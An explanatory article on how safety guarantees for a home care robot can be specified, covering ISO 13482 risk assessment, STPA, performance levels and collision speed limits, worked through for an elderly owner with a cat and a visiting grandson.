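# Safety guarantees for a home robot that protects its owner

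## What a protective home robot is and what a guarantee must say

*Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the safety standard ISO 13482, defines a personal care robot as one that acts directly to improve people's quality of life, excluding medical uses. When such a robot shares a home with a frail person, the family will usually want it never to injure that person, and to step in when something else is about to, such as a fall, a pan left on the stove or a second dose of the same pill. These two demands require different designs and different evidence, and a robot can meet one while failing badly at the other.

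Safety engineers use a few ordinary words in fixed senses. Harm means physical injury or damage to health, a definition ISO takes from its general machinery standard, ISO 12100. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a loose rug, a hot pan or the robot's elbow joint. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a frequent bruise and a rare broken hip can both deserve attention. ISO uses the term "safety-related object" for the people, domestic animals and property that the robot must avoid injuring or damaging. Which animals count depends on the robot's intended use, so they include cats if the robot is meant for homes with cats.

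The ISO standard describes three types of personal care robot. A mobile servant robot moves around to do serving tasks, such as handling objects or passing on information. It might bring a glass of water from the kitchen. A physical assistant robot supplements or strengthens the user's physical abilities. It may strap onto the user, like an exoskeleton, or be something the user can let go of, like a powered walking frame. A person carrier robot takes people to a destination, such as a self-driving seat that brings a resident from her flat to the dining room of a retirement home. In practice the types overlap. A mobile servant that offers its arm to someone rising from an armchair is also acting as a physical assistant, which creates a new hazard because the person now leans on the machine. The standard excludes medical devices, toys, flying robots and anything faster than 20 km/h.

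### Robots in homes in late 2026

The US company 1X markets its NEO as the first humanoid meant for the home. It opened pre-orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech overview from November 2026, reports that NEO is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body in a knitted suit instead of a hard torso, to make contact with people safer. The chores that 1X advertises are folding laundry, organising shelves and tidying, none of which involves protecting the owner. Cooking is off limits at first.

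On its order page, *NEO*, 1X offers early owners "basic autonomy" and a person to handle the rest. This person, whom 1X calls an Expert, is an employee in the United States who wears a VR headset and sees through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. The owner books a session and gives the Expert access by voice or phone. Light rings at the robot's ears change colour while a human has control. 1X promises to blur people in the video and lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. Smartmania points out that the robot stays out of these rooms even when it is working alone.

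It is unclear how much NEO can do without an Expert. The Wall Street Journal spent a day with it in October 2025 and saw it finish no task on its own, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. In February 2026, BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reported that NEO could manage only very simple actions alone, such as opening a door, and that anything over 30 seconds was probably too much. A product liability litigator writing on the legal site Mondaq in July 2026 put its autonomy at 60–70%, but gave no source and did not explain what the percentage measures. It is safest to assume that NEO will need a remote human for anything unfamiliar. That is tolerable for housework but a serious gap for protection, because the Expert comes by appointment and an owner's fall can't be scheduled. NEO can also be a physical hazard with a human at the controls.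 In an early press trial that Smartmania recounts, it nearly fell over while a person was steering it to close a dishwasher.

It is also unclear how many NEOs are in customers' homes. The litigator on Mondaq described many of the new humanoids as consumer products already in use in homes. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, published three months later, is more cautious and the better guide. It reported that 1X was still taking pre-orders and planned to start deliveries in the US in 2026 and in other countries from 2027.

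Figure, a Californian company, is further along in testing but behind in sales. Its Figure 03 is heavier. According to CzechCrunch's *Rozjel už čtyři miliardové firmy*, it is 172 cm tall, weighs 61 kg, carries up to 20 kg and has a top speed of 1.2 m/s. The company began early tests in homes in late 2025. In September 2026 it published the results of a trial in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that were new to the robot. The chores were picking up scattered toys, folding and putting away towels, and making a bed. *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column by Леви in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports 237 complete successes in 420 attempts, or 56%, with partial results counted as failures. Without pretraining on videos of human behaviour, the same model had a success rate of about 8%. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these results come from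 the company and have not been peer reviewed, and that the robot is not on sale.

One of Figure's demonstrations, extracting individual pills, comes closer to care. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, which presents an earlier version of the robot's control software, lists this among the new skills. Being able to pick up a pill doesn't mean the robot can tell whether its owner has already taken one. Figure's former head of product safety is suing the company and claims to have lost the job after warning that the robot was strong enough to break a human skull. Figure rejects the accusation, CzechCrunch reports.

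The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells a cheaper robot, the R1, for $4,900, but tells customers that most tasks will need remote operation. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged laundry folding and tidying to be the household tasks closest to deployment. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and developers seldom showed that a skill carried over to a new home. Figure's later trial did show this for laundry and tidying tasks, but the failure rate was still 44%.

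Counts of humanoid robots vary with the definition. About 2,500 shipped in 2024, and *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of about 82,000 for 2026. For 2025, Inc. Russia reports an International Federation of Robotics count of about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold, many of them to collect training data. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investor publication from Nexithon Technologies, cites an estimate by the founder of the component maker LinkerBot that 20,000 were installed that year, with only a few thousand doing any work and most of the others bought for entertainment. The projection for 2026 looks high, because Inc. Russia reports that the Chinese firm AgiBot shipped about 8,400 robots in the first half of 2026, or 44% of the total, which implies roughly 19,000 shipments in those six months. None of these figures counts only robots in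 homes, and that number is surely much smaller. By comparison, the International Federation of Robotics (2026) recorded almost 250,000 service robots shipped for professional use in 2025.

### The example household

The requirements are easier to compare using a single case, a woman of 82 who lives alone with a cat. She has brittle bones and mild memory loss, and her small grandson visits. Her robot has two arms, moves around the home by itself and weighs 30 kg, about the same as NEO, but it does not represent any particular product. Its controller is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. In ISO's terms, the robot is a mobile servant robot that will sometimes act as a physical assistant. This household makes safety harder to guarantee. Contact that would bruise a younger adult may break her wrist, the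 cat gets underfoot, the boy's head is at the height of the robot's hands, and she may forget by the afternoon what she told the robot in the morning.

### Not hurting and protecting

The no-harm requirement is that the robot must not cause harm, and the protective duty is that it must act to prevent harm from other causes. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics joined the two in one sentence, but engineers have to treat them separately. ISO 13482 deals with hazards that come from using the robot, including its battery, shape, motion and wrong decisions. It does not cover hazards that the robot plays no part in, such as a bath mat that slides under the owner's foot. The no-harm requirement and the protective duty can also conflict.

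Take a fall. She trips in the hall with the robot beside her, and it could try to catch her. Suppose she weighs 55 kg and has dropped 30 cm before the robot gets a grip, and that its arms give way by 20 cm as they slow her. The arms must then absorb the energy of a 50 cm drop over a distance of 20 cm, so the average force is

F = mg(1 + h/d) = 55 × 9.8 × (1 + 0.30/0.20) ≈ 1,350 newtons,

where *h* is the drop before the catch and *d* the stopping distance. That is two and a half times her weight, and it acts on whatever the robot has hold of, perhaps a forearm or the ribs. A robot like NEO probably could not supply it. SlashGear gives NEO's maximum lift as 154 pounds, which corresponds to about 690 newtons, and a 30 kg machine that grabs a falling adult may well come down on top of her. The same article describes synthetic tendons that limit how much force NEO can exert by accident. This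 is a sensible way to meet the no-harm requirement, and it also caps what the robot can do in a rescue. If it keeps its arms still, it causes no harm at all and she may break a hip on the floor.

At three on a winter morning, the owner heads for the front door in her nightdress, convinced that it is afternoon. The robot could block the doorway without touching her, but she might push against it and lose her balance. If she is leaving because there is smoke in the kitchen, the robot has blocked her way out. Even when it is right about the danger, it harms her liberty by confining her to her home. Whether anyone may do that depends largely on her decision-making capacity, meaning her ability to understand, weigh and communicate that particular decision at that moment.

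A robot can fail to protect its owner by stopping. ISO defines a protective stop as an interruption that allows "an orderly cessation of motion for safeguarding purposes", and a robot may make one whenever anyone enters a zone around it. Suppose the owner is lying on the kitchen floor inside that zone, asking for the telephone. The robot halts. It is in what ISO calls a safe state, because the robot itself presents no impending hazard, but she is no better off than if she lived without it. Stopping can also be dangerous. At a trade show in June 2026, a humanoid of about 80 kg from the German company Neura Robotics walked on stage with a tray and toppled backwards. Qualcomm, whose equipment it was carrying, blamed a lost connection that had triggered the robot's safe-fall mode, Inc. Russia reports. A controlled fall may be the best option on an empty stage, but it could injure a small child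 standing nearby.

A robot that stands unpowered in a cupboard meets the no-harm requirement almost perfectly but does not fulfil the protective duty at all, so the two need different measures. For the no-harm requirement, the guarantee sets a maximum number of harms that the robot causes per hour of operation. For the protective duty, it sets a minimum probability that the robot acts adequately and in time, given that a danger has arisen. This probability is much harder to estimate from ordinary use. Every hour of operation tests whether the robot hurts its owner, but if she falls once a year, ten years in her home provide only ten tests of whether it responds.

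### From a promise to a guarantee

The promise "It will keep you safe" cannot work as a guarantee, because almost nothing that happens would clearly break it. If the owner falls in the bath while the robot is charging in the hall, the manufacturer can reply that the promise was never meant to cover baths, charging time, or falls.

A percentage alone does not fix this. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the mistakes. A hundred badly folded towels would be a nuisance, but even one mistake in 10,000 movements could crush a finger. Figure's 56% is more informative than most claims about home robots because the company specified the chores, the homes and what counted as success. But it measures finished housework, not how often the robot bumped into something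 while doing it.

A guarantee, in the sense that is useful here, has five parts:

- the harm in question;
- the operating conditions, meaning the homes, people, tasks and states of the robot for which the claim holds;
- the permitted failure rate;
- the evidence;
- what happens when the conditions do not hold.

Take the promise "If you fall, the robot will look after you." Rewritten for the example household, with illustrative numbers, it might become:

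| Part | Rewritten promise |
|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or illness that gets worse because she lies on the floor without help. The fall itself is outside the promise. |
| Conditions | She falls in the living room, kitchen, hall or bedroom, with the doors between them open. The robot is on, has enough charge and has a working connection. |
| Failure rate | In at most 1 such fall in 20, the robot fails to call her family or the emergency service within two minutes. |
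| Evidence | At least 59 staged falls in a row without a miss, in homes that the developers did not use for training. |
| Outside the conditions | A separate monitoring service phones her family if the robot's regular signal stops. She keeps an alarm pendant for the other rooms. |

The robot is tested on 59 falls because, if it missed 1 fall in 20, its chance of passing 59 independent tests without a miss would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. Passing all 59 is therefore fair evidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 20. But these falls are staged, and an actor dropping onto a mat may look quite different to a camera from an old woman sliding down a wall. The monitoring service has to be separate from the robot because a robot without a connection cannot report that it is offline.

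This version is much less comforting than the original, but more useful to her family. They would see at once that it leaves out the bathroom, where the floor is wet and she is alone behind a closed door. She may have made that room off limits to the robot for privacy, as NEO's owners can. To have it covered, she would need to let the robot in or install a sensor other than a camera. Otherwise, she would have to rely on the pendant there, and on remembering to wear it.

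## Finding the hazards and setting how reliable each safeguard must be

The rewritten promise about falls covers one harm. The manufacturer does a risk assessment to find out which other harms need a guarantee and how strict each guarantee must be. The general method comes from ISO 12100, and ISO 13482 adapts it to personal care robots. The manufacturer decides what the robot is for and where it will work, lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each, reduces the risks that are too high and judges what remains. A protective measure can create a new hazard, so the manufacturer repeats these steps until every remaining risk is acceptable.

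The standard gives no number for "acceptable". ISO's (2019) guidelines on applying it leave that decision to the manufacturer, who is supposed to go by "the current values of society". The company that wants to sell the robot therefore decides how much danger its customers should accept. It normally has to give its reasons, so outsiders can at least dispute them.

### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

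ISO's guidelines include a worked example close to this household, a robot that helps elderly people at home by bringing things from other rooms, taking dirty cups back to the kitchen and pouring drinks from bottles. It is 1.5 m tall, weighs 150 kg, has one arm and moves at up to 1 m/s. The assessment then narrows the conditions of use, partly to make the rest of the work easier. The home must have no steps and only slopes below 5°. The robot must not handle anything sharp, burning or very hot, so it could not bring the owner a cup of tea.

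The owner will ask the robot for tea even if hot drinks are outside its intended use. This is reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the manufacturer has to plan for it. A temperature sensor in the gripper, for example, could keep the robot from picking up a hot mug. A warning in the manual would do much less, because an owner with memory loss may forget it. If she will want tea every day, it is more honest to count hot drinks as intended use and address the risk of scalding.

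According to ISO's guidelines, a robot that serves food and also manages and dispenses medication to a patient is both a mobile servant robot and a medical robot, so its manufacturer has to consider the medical device standards as well. A robot that only fetches a box the owner names probably wouldn't count as a medical robot, but one that works out which pill is due probably would.

A robot that takes spoken instructions has no fixed list of tasks to assess. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a program, SafeGate, that runs a small hazard analysis on every command. A language model receives the command, a description of the room, a profile of the user and a list of what the robot can do. The model looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards in the task, the surroundings and the user's condition.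 For "bring me my soup", it might list the hot liquid, the cat on the route and the owner's weak grip. This could catch combinations of hazards that the manufacturer didn't foresee. But a language model can also overlook hazards, so SafeGate can add to the manufacturer's assessment, not replace it.

### Looking for hazards

ISO 13482 has an annex of typical hazards and warns that it is incomplete. The manufacturer must search each new design for others, with particular attention to eight points. In the example household, they might turn up the following:

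- Wrong autonomous decisions: the robot mistakes a full cup for an empty one and turns it upside down over the dishwasher.
- Differences in people's knowledge, experience and physical condition: the owner has brittle bones and forgets instructions, and her grandson sees a climbing frame.
- Normal robot movements that people do not expect: the arm swings out to put a plate away just as she leans forward.
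- Unexpected movements by people and animals: the cat jumps down from a cupboard in front of the robot.
- Unintended robot movements: a faulty joint makes the arm jerk.
- Unexpected floors and surroundings: the kitchen tiles are wet.
- Uncertainty about the objects that the robot handles: the handle of the mug is cracked.
- Fit with the human body, for robots that support or carry people: she takes the robot's arm to stand up, and it is too high for her shoulder.

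Only the jerking joint involves a broken robot. In the other seven cases, the machinery may be in perfect order.

These eight points give more guidance than the current standard for factory robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 listed six areas that a risk assessment had to consider, while the 2025 edition just refers to ISO 12100. Pets may lose some protection under the next edition of ISO 13482. The scope of its draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), is "limited primarily to human safety" and omits the current edition's mention of domestic animals.

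### Estimating and reducing the risks

The method in ISO's guidelines uses four questions to estimate the risk from each hazard. Is the injury slight and usually reversible, or serious and usually irreversible? Is the person seldom or often exposed to the hazard? Is the dangerous event very unlikely, likely to happen sometime, or frequent? Can the person notice it and get out of the way? The answers give a risk index from 1 to 6, where 1 and 2 are low, 3 and 4 medium, and 5 and 6 high.

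The owner's age changes two of these answers. Because her bones are brittle, a knock from the arm that would slightly injure a younger adult would seriously injure her. She also may not step back in time, as a younger adult would. A manufacturer therefore cannot apply an assessment made for one group of users to another, even when the robot is the same.

The manufacturer then reduces the risks in a fixed order of preference: safe design, safeguards, and finally instructions and warnings. *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots*, a presentation by Jacobs of the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, gives the example of an arm that could crush someone. The first choice is to fit motors too weak to do it, the second is to limit the arm's force through the control system, and the last is to put up a sign telling people to keep their distance. Design comes first because a weak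 motor stays weak even when the software crashes. Signs come last because people have to read, remember and obey them, which neither the owner nor her grandson is likely to do. Instructions are useful mainly for the rest of her family, who can set up the rooms and check the robot.

The table applies this order to seven hazards. The measures are illustrations, and a real assessment would have many more rows.

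| Hazard | Safe design | Safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot drink: the robot lets go of a mug before she has hold of it | Lidded mug, half full; the robot puts it on the table and does not hand it over | The gripper opens only when the mug is resting on something | She knocks the mug over herself |
| Collision on the stairs: the robot backs into her on the top step | The robot lives on the ground floor and cannot climb | No-go zone around the stairs, with a separate sensor for people nearby | She bumps into it at the bottom and falls off the last step |
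| Trapped finger: the elbow closes on a finger | Soft covers, and no gaps that a finger fits into | The arm stops and opens again when it meets resistance | A bruise before the arm stops |
| Wrong pills: two boxes look alike | The robot does not handle medicine; a locked dispenser does | If it must fetch a box, it reads the code and checks with a relative | Someone fills the dispenser wrongly |
| Grandson climbing: he hangs from an arm and the robot tips onto him | Low centre of gravity, and arms that give way under his weight | A load sensor stops all movement and triggers a call to an adult | He climbs it while it is switched off |
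| Cat underfoot: the robot rolls over a paw or tail | Low speed, and a skirt that reaches almost to the floor | A sensor near the floor makes the robot stop | The cat jumps in from above, out of the sensor's view |
| Battery fire: a damaged battery overheats while charging | A fireproof case, and a charger well away from her bed and the front door | A temperature sensor cuts off the charger | A damaged cell catches fire with the charger off |

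In the row on pills, the robot checks with a relative because the owner may not remember which pills she has already taken. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (Benali and Caleb-Solly, 2024) describes an assistive robot that goes to fetch someone's medicine, finds several boxes, and asks the user which one to bring. That is sensible only if the user has a good memory.

ISO 13482 requires the manufacturer to evaluate the risk that remains after all these measures and to prove that it is acceptable. For the trapped finger, this might mean showing that the arm may bruise the finger but will never break it. If the manufacturer takes its force limits from published research, it must also show that they suit the people in question, since limits for healthy adults may be too high for an 82-year-old with brittle bones.

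### Accidents in which nothing fails

Many hazard analyses start from a part and work out what happens if it breaks. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every part does its job, which Leveson's *STPA Handbook* attributes to unsafe interactions between components. Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024) gives the well-known example of the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed although no component had failed. During the descent, its legs unfolded as planned, and the sensors in its feet picked up the vibration. The computer received the signal and shut down the engine as specified, and the lander fell to the surface at about 80 km/h.

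An STPA has four steps. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws the system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback, works out when each command would be unsafe, and looks for the causes. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) lists the ways a command can be unsafe. It may be missing when needed, given when it would cause harm, too early or too late, or, if continuous, too long or too short.

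Suppose the owner is walking down the hall with one hand on the robot's arm. The loss to prevent is a broken hip, and the command is "stop". If the command is missing, the robot may pull her along after she stumbles. The command can also be unsafe when it is given correctly. If the cat runs across the hall, the sensor near the floor detects it and the robot stops abruptly, as specified in the table. The owner, who is in mid-step with her weight on the arm, keeps moving, loses her grip and falls. The safeguard for the cat has injured her, even though the sensor, the software and the brakes all worked.

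The cause is that the controller's model of the situation includes a cat in the way but not a person leaning on the arm. One solution is to brake more gently whenever the arm is carrying weight. A robot moving at speed *v* with deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At a gentle 0.3 m/s², it needs about 1.7 m to stop from 1 m/s, which is too far to avoid the cat, but only 15 cm from 0.3 m/s. The new safety requirement is therefore a speed limit of about 0.3 m/s while she is holding on, which few people would have found by asking which part might break.

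In STPA, a missing command can be an unsafe control action just as a wrong one can, so the method also suits the robot's protective duty. One example is "The robot does not phone for help while she is on the floor." The method takes work because, as Benali and Caleb-Solly point out, the analyst has to adapt it to each task. It also doesn't show how often an accident will happen, so engineers need failure rates to estimate that.

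### Performance levels

Stopping the arm when it meets resistance is a safety function, a function of the control system whose failure would raise the risk. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 defines performance levels (PL) that limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously, from a (the most lenient) to e (the strictest).

The manufacturer finds the level that a safety function requires by using a diagram, which the compliance website Certifico reproduces. The diagram branches on whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether exposure is rare or frequent, and whether the person can avoid the harm. ISO's guidelines include the likelihood of the dangerous event in exposure. The required level starts at a and rises by two for a serious injury, by one for frequent exposure, and by one more if the person can hardly avoid the harm.

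The function that frees a trapped finger needs PL b for a healthy adult who is often near the robot, because that person would probably get a bruise and could pull away. The owner may suffer a fracture and may not react in time, so the same function needs PL e for her. Jacobs reports that the standard for industrial robots requires PL d. The manufacturer can build a more reliable safety function or make the arm too weak to break a finger. A weak arm would make the injury slight rather than serious and lower the required level from e to c, which is another reason to begin with safe design.

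ISO 13482 recommends reliability levels for safeguards on typical robots, but only as guidance. A manufacturer whose own assessment gives a lower level may use that level if it has good reasons and records them in the technical file. The 2024 draft of the next edition puts its performance requirements for safety functions in a binding annex, which may leave manufacturers less room to do this.

A dangerous failure is one that prevents the safety function from working. A faulty sensor that makes the robot stop for no reason is a nuisance, but not a dangerous failure. The table gives the permitted rates of dangerous failure listed in *PL (Performance Level)*, a web page by the sensor manufacturer Keyence. The last column converts them into failures per year for 100,000 robots that each run 10 hours a day.

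| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures of one function per year in 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 3,650 to 36,500 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,095 to 3,650 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 365 to 1,095 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 36 to 365 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 4 to 36 |

The rate applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor, and engineers add the rates of its parts, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* explains. Suppose the sensor fails 7 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ times and the brake 3 × 10⁻⁷ times. Each part is good enough for PL d, but the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the whole function reaches only PL c.

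One failure in a million hours is one in 114 years of continuous operation, so engineers calculate such rates instead of waiting to observe failures. They base the calculation on how long each component usually lasts, whether a second channel can take over, what share of dangerous faults the system detects by itself, and how well it resists a single cause that disables both channels.

For a robot that balances on two legs, this calculation can't be completed for the last link, the stop itself. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system built around a Unitree G1 humanoid. Established methods could assess the light curtain, the emergency stop button and the safety controller, but not the stop. An ordinary machine stops safely when it loses power, but a walking humanoid falls over. It has to keep balancing to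 stand still, and the software that does this has no established failure rate and therefore no PL. If the owner's robot walks on two legs, its protective stop has no PL either. A robot on a wide, stable base with wheels avoids the problem, which is a strong argument against legs when the owner is frail.

### From failures to injuries

PL d sounds strict, and for a single household it is. At 10 hours a day, a robot runs for 3,650 hours a year, so even at the upper end of the range it would have one dangerous failure of a given function in about 270 years. A fleet is different:

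100,000 robots × 10 hours × 365 days = 3.65 × 10⁸ hours a year.

Multiplying by 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ gives roughly 36 to 365 dangerous failures a year. This is for one function, and a robot has several.

A dangerous failure causes an injury only if someone needs the safety function while it is out of order and the contact is hard enough to do damage. If the protective stop fails while the owner is asleep and an engineer repairs it before breakfast, nobody gets hurt. Suppose a failure goes unnoticed for five hours, someone steps in front of the robot once an hour, and 1 in 50 of these encounters ends in an injury. Each failure then causes 0.1 injuries on average, which amounts to about 4 to 36 injuries a year across the fleet. These assumptions are invented, but the calculation shows that the injury rate depends on the household as well as the electronics. In a home with a small child, people will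 be in the robot's way much more often than once an hour.

### When a working system is wrong

People can also get hurt without any failure of this kind. The grandson is hiding under a blanket on the sofa. The camera delivers a sharp image and the processor runs normally, but the neural network classifies the heap as laundry, and the robot reaches down to pick it up. Every self-test would pass, and the event would not count as a dangerous failure, because a performance level covers faults in the safety control system and this system misjudged the scene while in working order.

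*Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016), which applies ISO 13482 to farm robots, comes to a similar view. It hypothesizes that a required performance level does not directly concern the algorithms, because it is about functional safety, not how well they perform. The standards' rules for software govern how people develop it, but do not set a maximum rate at which a network may mistake a child for laundry. The committee that wrote ISO 13482 knew that sensing was a weak point. A draft that Jacobs presents required PL e for collision avoidance in larger person carriers, with a footnote saying that the sensors might not be able to achieve this. In that case, the manufacturer was to reduce the sensors' limitations as far as reasonably practicable, with no numerical target.

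IEC/TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people, includes information about children. But according to *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), existing safety references apply mostly to industrial settings. A sensor that reliably detects an adult walking across a factory floor may be much less reliable at detecting a child under a blanket.

Misjudgements are probably the larger problem. Rachman and colleagues imagine a robot that gets 99% of its 10,000 daily movements right, which means it makes 10 mistakes an hour over a 10-hour day. If only 1 in 100,000 of these mistakes is dangerous, the robot still makes 10⁻⁴ dangerous mistakes an hour. That rate is 100 times the upper limit for PL d and adds up to 36,500 dangerous mistakes a year across the fleet. To meet the limit, no more than 1 mistake in 10 million, or 1 movement in a billion, could be dangerous. The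 comparison is rough because a dangerous mistake and a failed safety function are different events, but the gap is too large to depend on the details.

The most practical remedy is to put a simple safeguard between the network and the person. A force limit with its own sensor and a high performance level works the same way whether or not the network has recognised the boy. It would not stop the robot from grabbing the blanket, but it could keep the grip from hurting him. It would not stop the robot from handing over the wrong pills, because handing over the right ones takes the same force. The manufacturer must either measure how often the robot makes this kind of mistake, which takes an enormous number of test hours if the mistake is rare, or leave the pills to the locked dispenser.

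## Limiting the harm the robot's own body can do

Besides limiting force, a manufacturer can make the robot's body safer by keeping it light and slow. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½*mv*², so halving the mass halves the energy, and halving the speed cuts it to a quarter.

At 30 kg, the owner's robot is light for a humanoid. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group at the engineering association IEEE, gives the average humanoid's height as 163 cm and its weight as 66 kg. The makers, except 1X and Clone, cover their robots in hard metal alloys, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

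Padding lowers the peak force of a knock by making it last longer, and it spreads that force over more skin. A compliant joint has a spring or flexible tendon between the motor and the arm. This part flexes when the arm hits someone, so at first the person feels the weight of the light outer arm but not the heavy motor. A springy arm is less accurate, though, because it sways when it stops. The control system can limit force by stopping or reversing a joint that meets too much resistance. It can also monitor the space around the robot and slow or stop it when someone comes near.

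### How fast the robot may bump into someone

The usual method for turning force limits into speed limits comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. ISO merged the specification into its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains the method's derivation step by step and reports that it is unchanged in Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025.

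The model treats the robot and the part of the body it hits as two blocks with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass *m* and arrives at speed *v*. The body part has an effective mass *M* and is at rest, and the spring, with stiffness *k*, stands for the flesh. When the spring is at its shortest, both blocks move at the same speed, which is *mv*/(*m* + *M*) because the total momentum stays the same. By then the blocks have lost kinetic energy of ½μ*v*², where μ = *mM*/(*m* + *M*) is called the reduced mass. That energy is now in the spring, which stores *F*²/(2*k*) when it pushes back with force *F*. Setting the two equal gives the permitted speed:

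*v* = *F* / √(μ*k*)

For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 has a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg. The limit doubles to 280 newtons if the contact lasts less than half a second and the person is free to recoil. The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its load, so the owner's robot counts as 15 kg with empty hands. Then

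μ = 15 × 40 / (15 + 40) ≈ 10.9 kg

*v* = 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 m/s,

which is a slow stroll. The half-mass rule suits an arm bolted to a bench. If the whole robot rolls into her, it is more cautious to count all 30 kg. The table shows how the answer changes with the mass, and what happens if her back is against a wall. In that case she cannot recoil, so the last column uses the 140-newton limit and treats her body as immovable.

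| What hits her chest | Effective mass | Permitted speed, free to recoil | Permitted speed, back against a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A light arm with compliant joints | 3 kg | 1.06 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| The robot, by the half-mass rule | 15 kg | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| The whole robot | 30 kg | 0.43 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| An average humanoid, whole body | 66 kg | 0.35 m/s | 0.11 m/s |

The robot's safe speed depends more on whether it could trap its owner against a wall than on how much it weighs. A speed that is safe in the middle of the living room may be more than twice the safe speed in a narrow kitchen, where the robot could trap its owner against the worktop.

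Padding helps by lowering the stiffness. A layer as soft as the chest itself would halve the combined stiffness and raise the 0.54 m/s to 0.76 m/s, provided that it can compress by about 11 mm. A force limit in software works better against slow squeezing than against a sudden knock. In the 15 kg example, the force peaks about 33 milliseconds after first contact, which leaves the controller little time to detect the contact and reverse a heavy joint. Protection against knocks therefore has to come from low mass, low speed and padding.

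The speed in the formula is the relative speed of robot and person. If the grandson runs into the robot at 2 m/s, the contact is almost four times faster than the adult limit, even though the robot is standing still. Zanella and colleagues raise this case to ask what a robot could do to remain safe. The padding alone would have to absorb the collision.

ISO/TS 15066 also limits pressure, because the same force does more damage through the prongs of a fork than through a padded forearm. Partly for reasons like this, the 2025 standard no longer treats any robot as collaborative in itself. An engineer can validate only an application, meaning a particular robot with a particular tool and task. This is manageable in a factory, where the tool seldom changes, but a home robot changes its tool whenever it picks something up. It would need a lower speed limit when holding scissors than when holding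 a sponge.

### Whose bodies the limits came from

Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe slowly against 29 regions of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based on these pain thresholds and on earlier recommendations from German accident insurers. The standard doubles the limits for brief contact, an extrapolation that Zanella and colleagues describe as consistent with experimental and biomechanical evidence.

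Later tests measured brief contact directly. DGUV (2019), the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, published a study to test whether people tolerate more force when the contact is shorter, using probes of different shapes. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, reported on studies in which over 100 people were struck by a pendulum and pressed with a probe. It calculated separate limits for brief and sustained contact for all 29 body parts. The insurers commissioned this research to protect workers, particularly in the wood and metal trades.

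Neither the owner nor her grandson is much like the people tested in Mainz. Pain is a reasonable warning sign in a healthy adult because it normally starts well before injury. Osteoporosis weakens bones without necessarily making the skin more sensitive, so the gap between a force that hurts and a force that breaks a rib is probably narrower for the owner. The Mainz thresholds are not enough to determine how much narrower it is. Halving the force limit as a precaution would reduce the permitted speed proportionally, from 0.54 m/s to 0.27 m/s, but the factor of two would be a guess.

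The formula can mislead when applied to the boy. If his chest has an effective mass of 10 kg and every other value stays the same, the permitted speed rises to 0.72 m/s, because a lighter body moves out of the way more easily. This doesn't justify driving faster near small children, because the stiffness and force limit are those of an adult chest, and the robot is more likely to hit the boy's head anyway. ISO/TS 15066 does not double its limits for the skull, forehead or face, even for brief contact.

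The model also covers only harm at the point of contact, not harm from a fall that follows. In the 15 kg example, the knock leaves her chest moving backwards at 0.15 m/s or more. A steady adult would take a small step, but an unsteady woman of 82 might fall, and the fall could break her hip. For her, a contact limit should depend on how hard a push she can withstand without losing her balance, which may be much less than the push that hurts.

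### Measuring the force

A calculated speed is only a starting point, because real robots have edges, flexible parts and delays that the two-block model leaves out. IFA, the insurers' research institute for occupational safety, says users must measure the impact to be sure a robot stays within the limits. Its guideline includes a conversion table because the springs in the measuring devices are sometimes stiffer or softer than the body part. COVR's test protocol *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object (peak pressure)* covers collisions in which the body part can move away.

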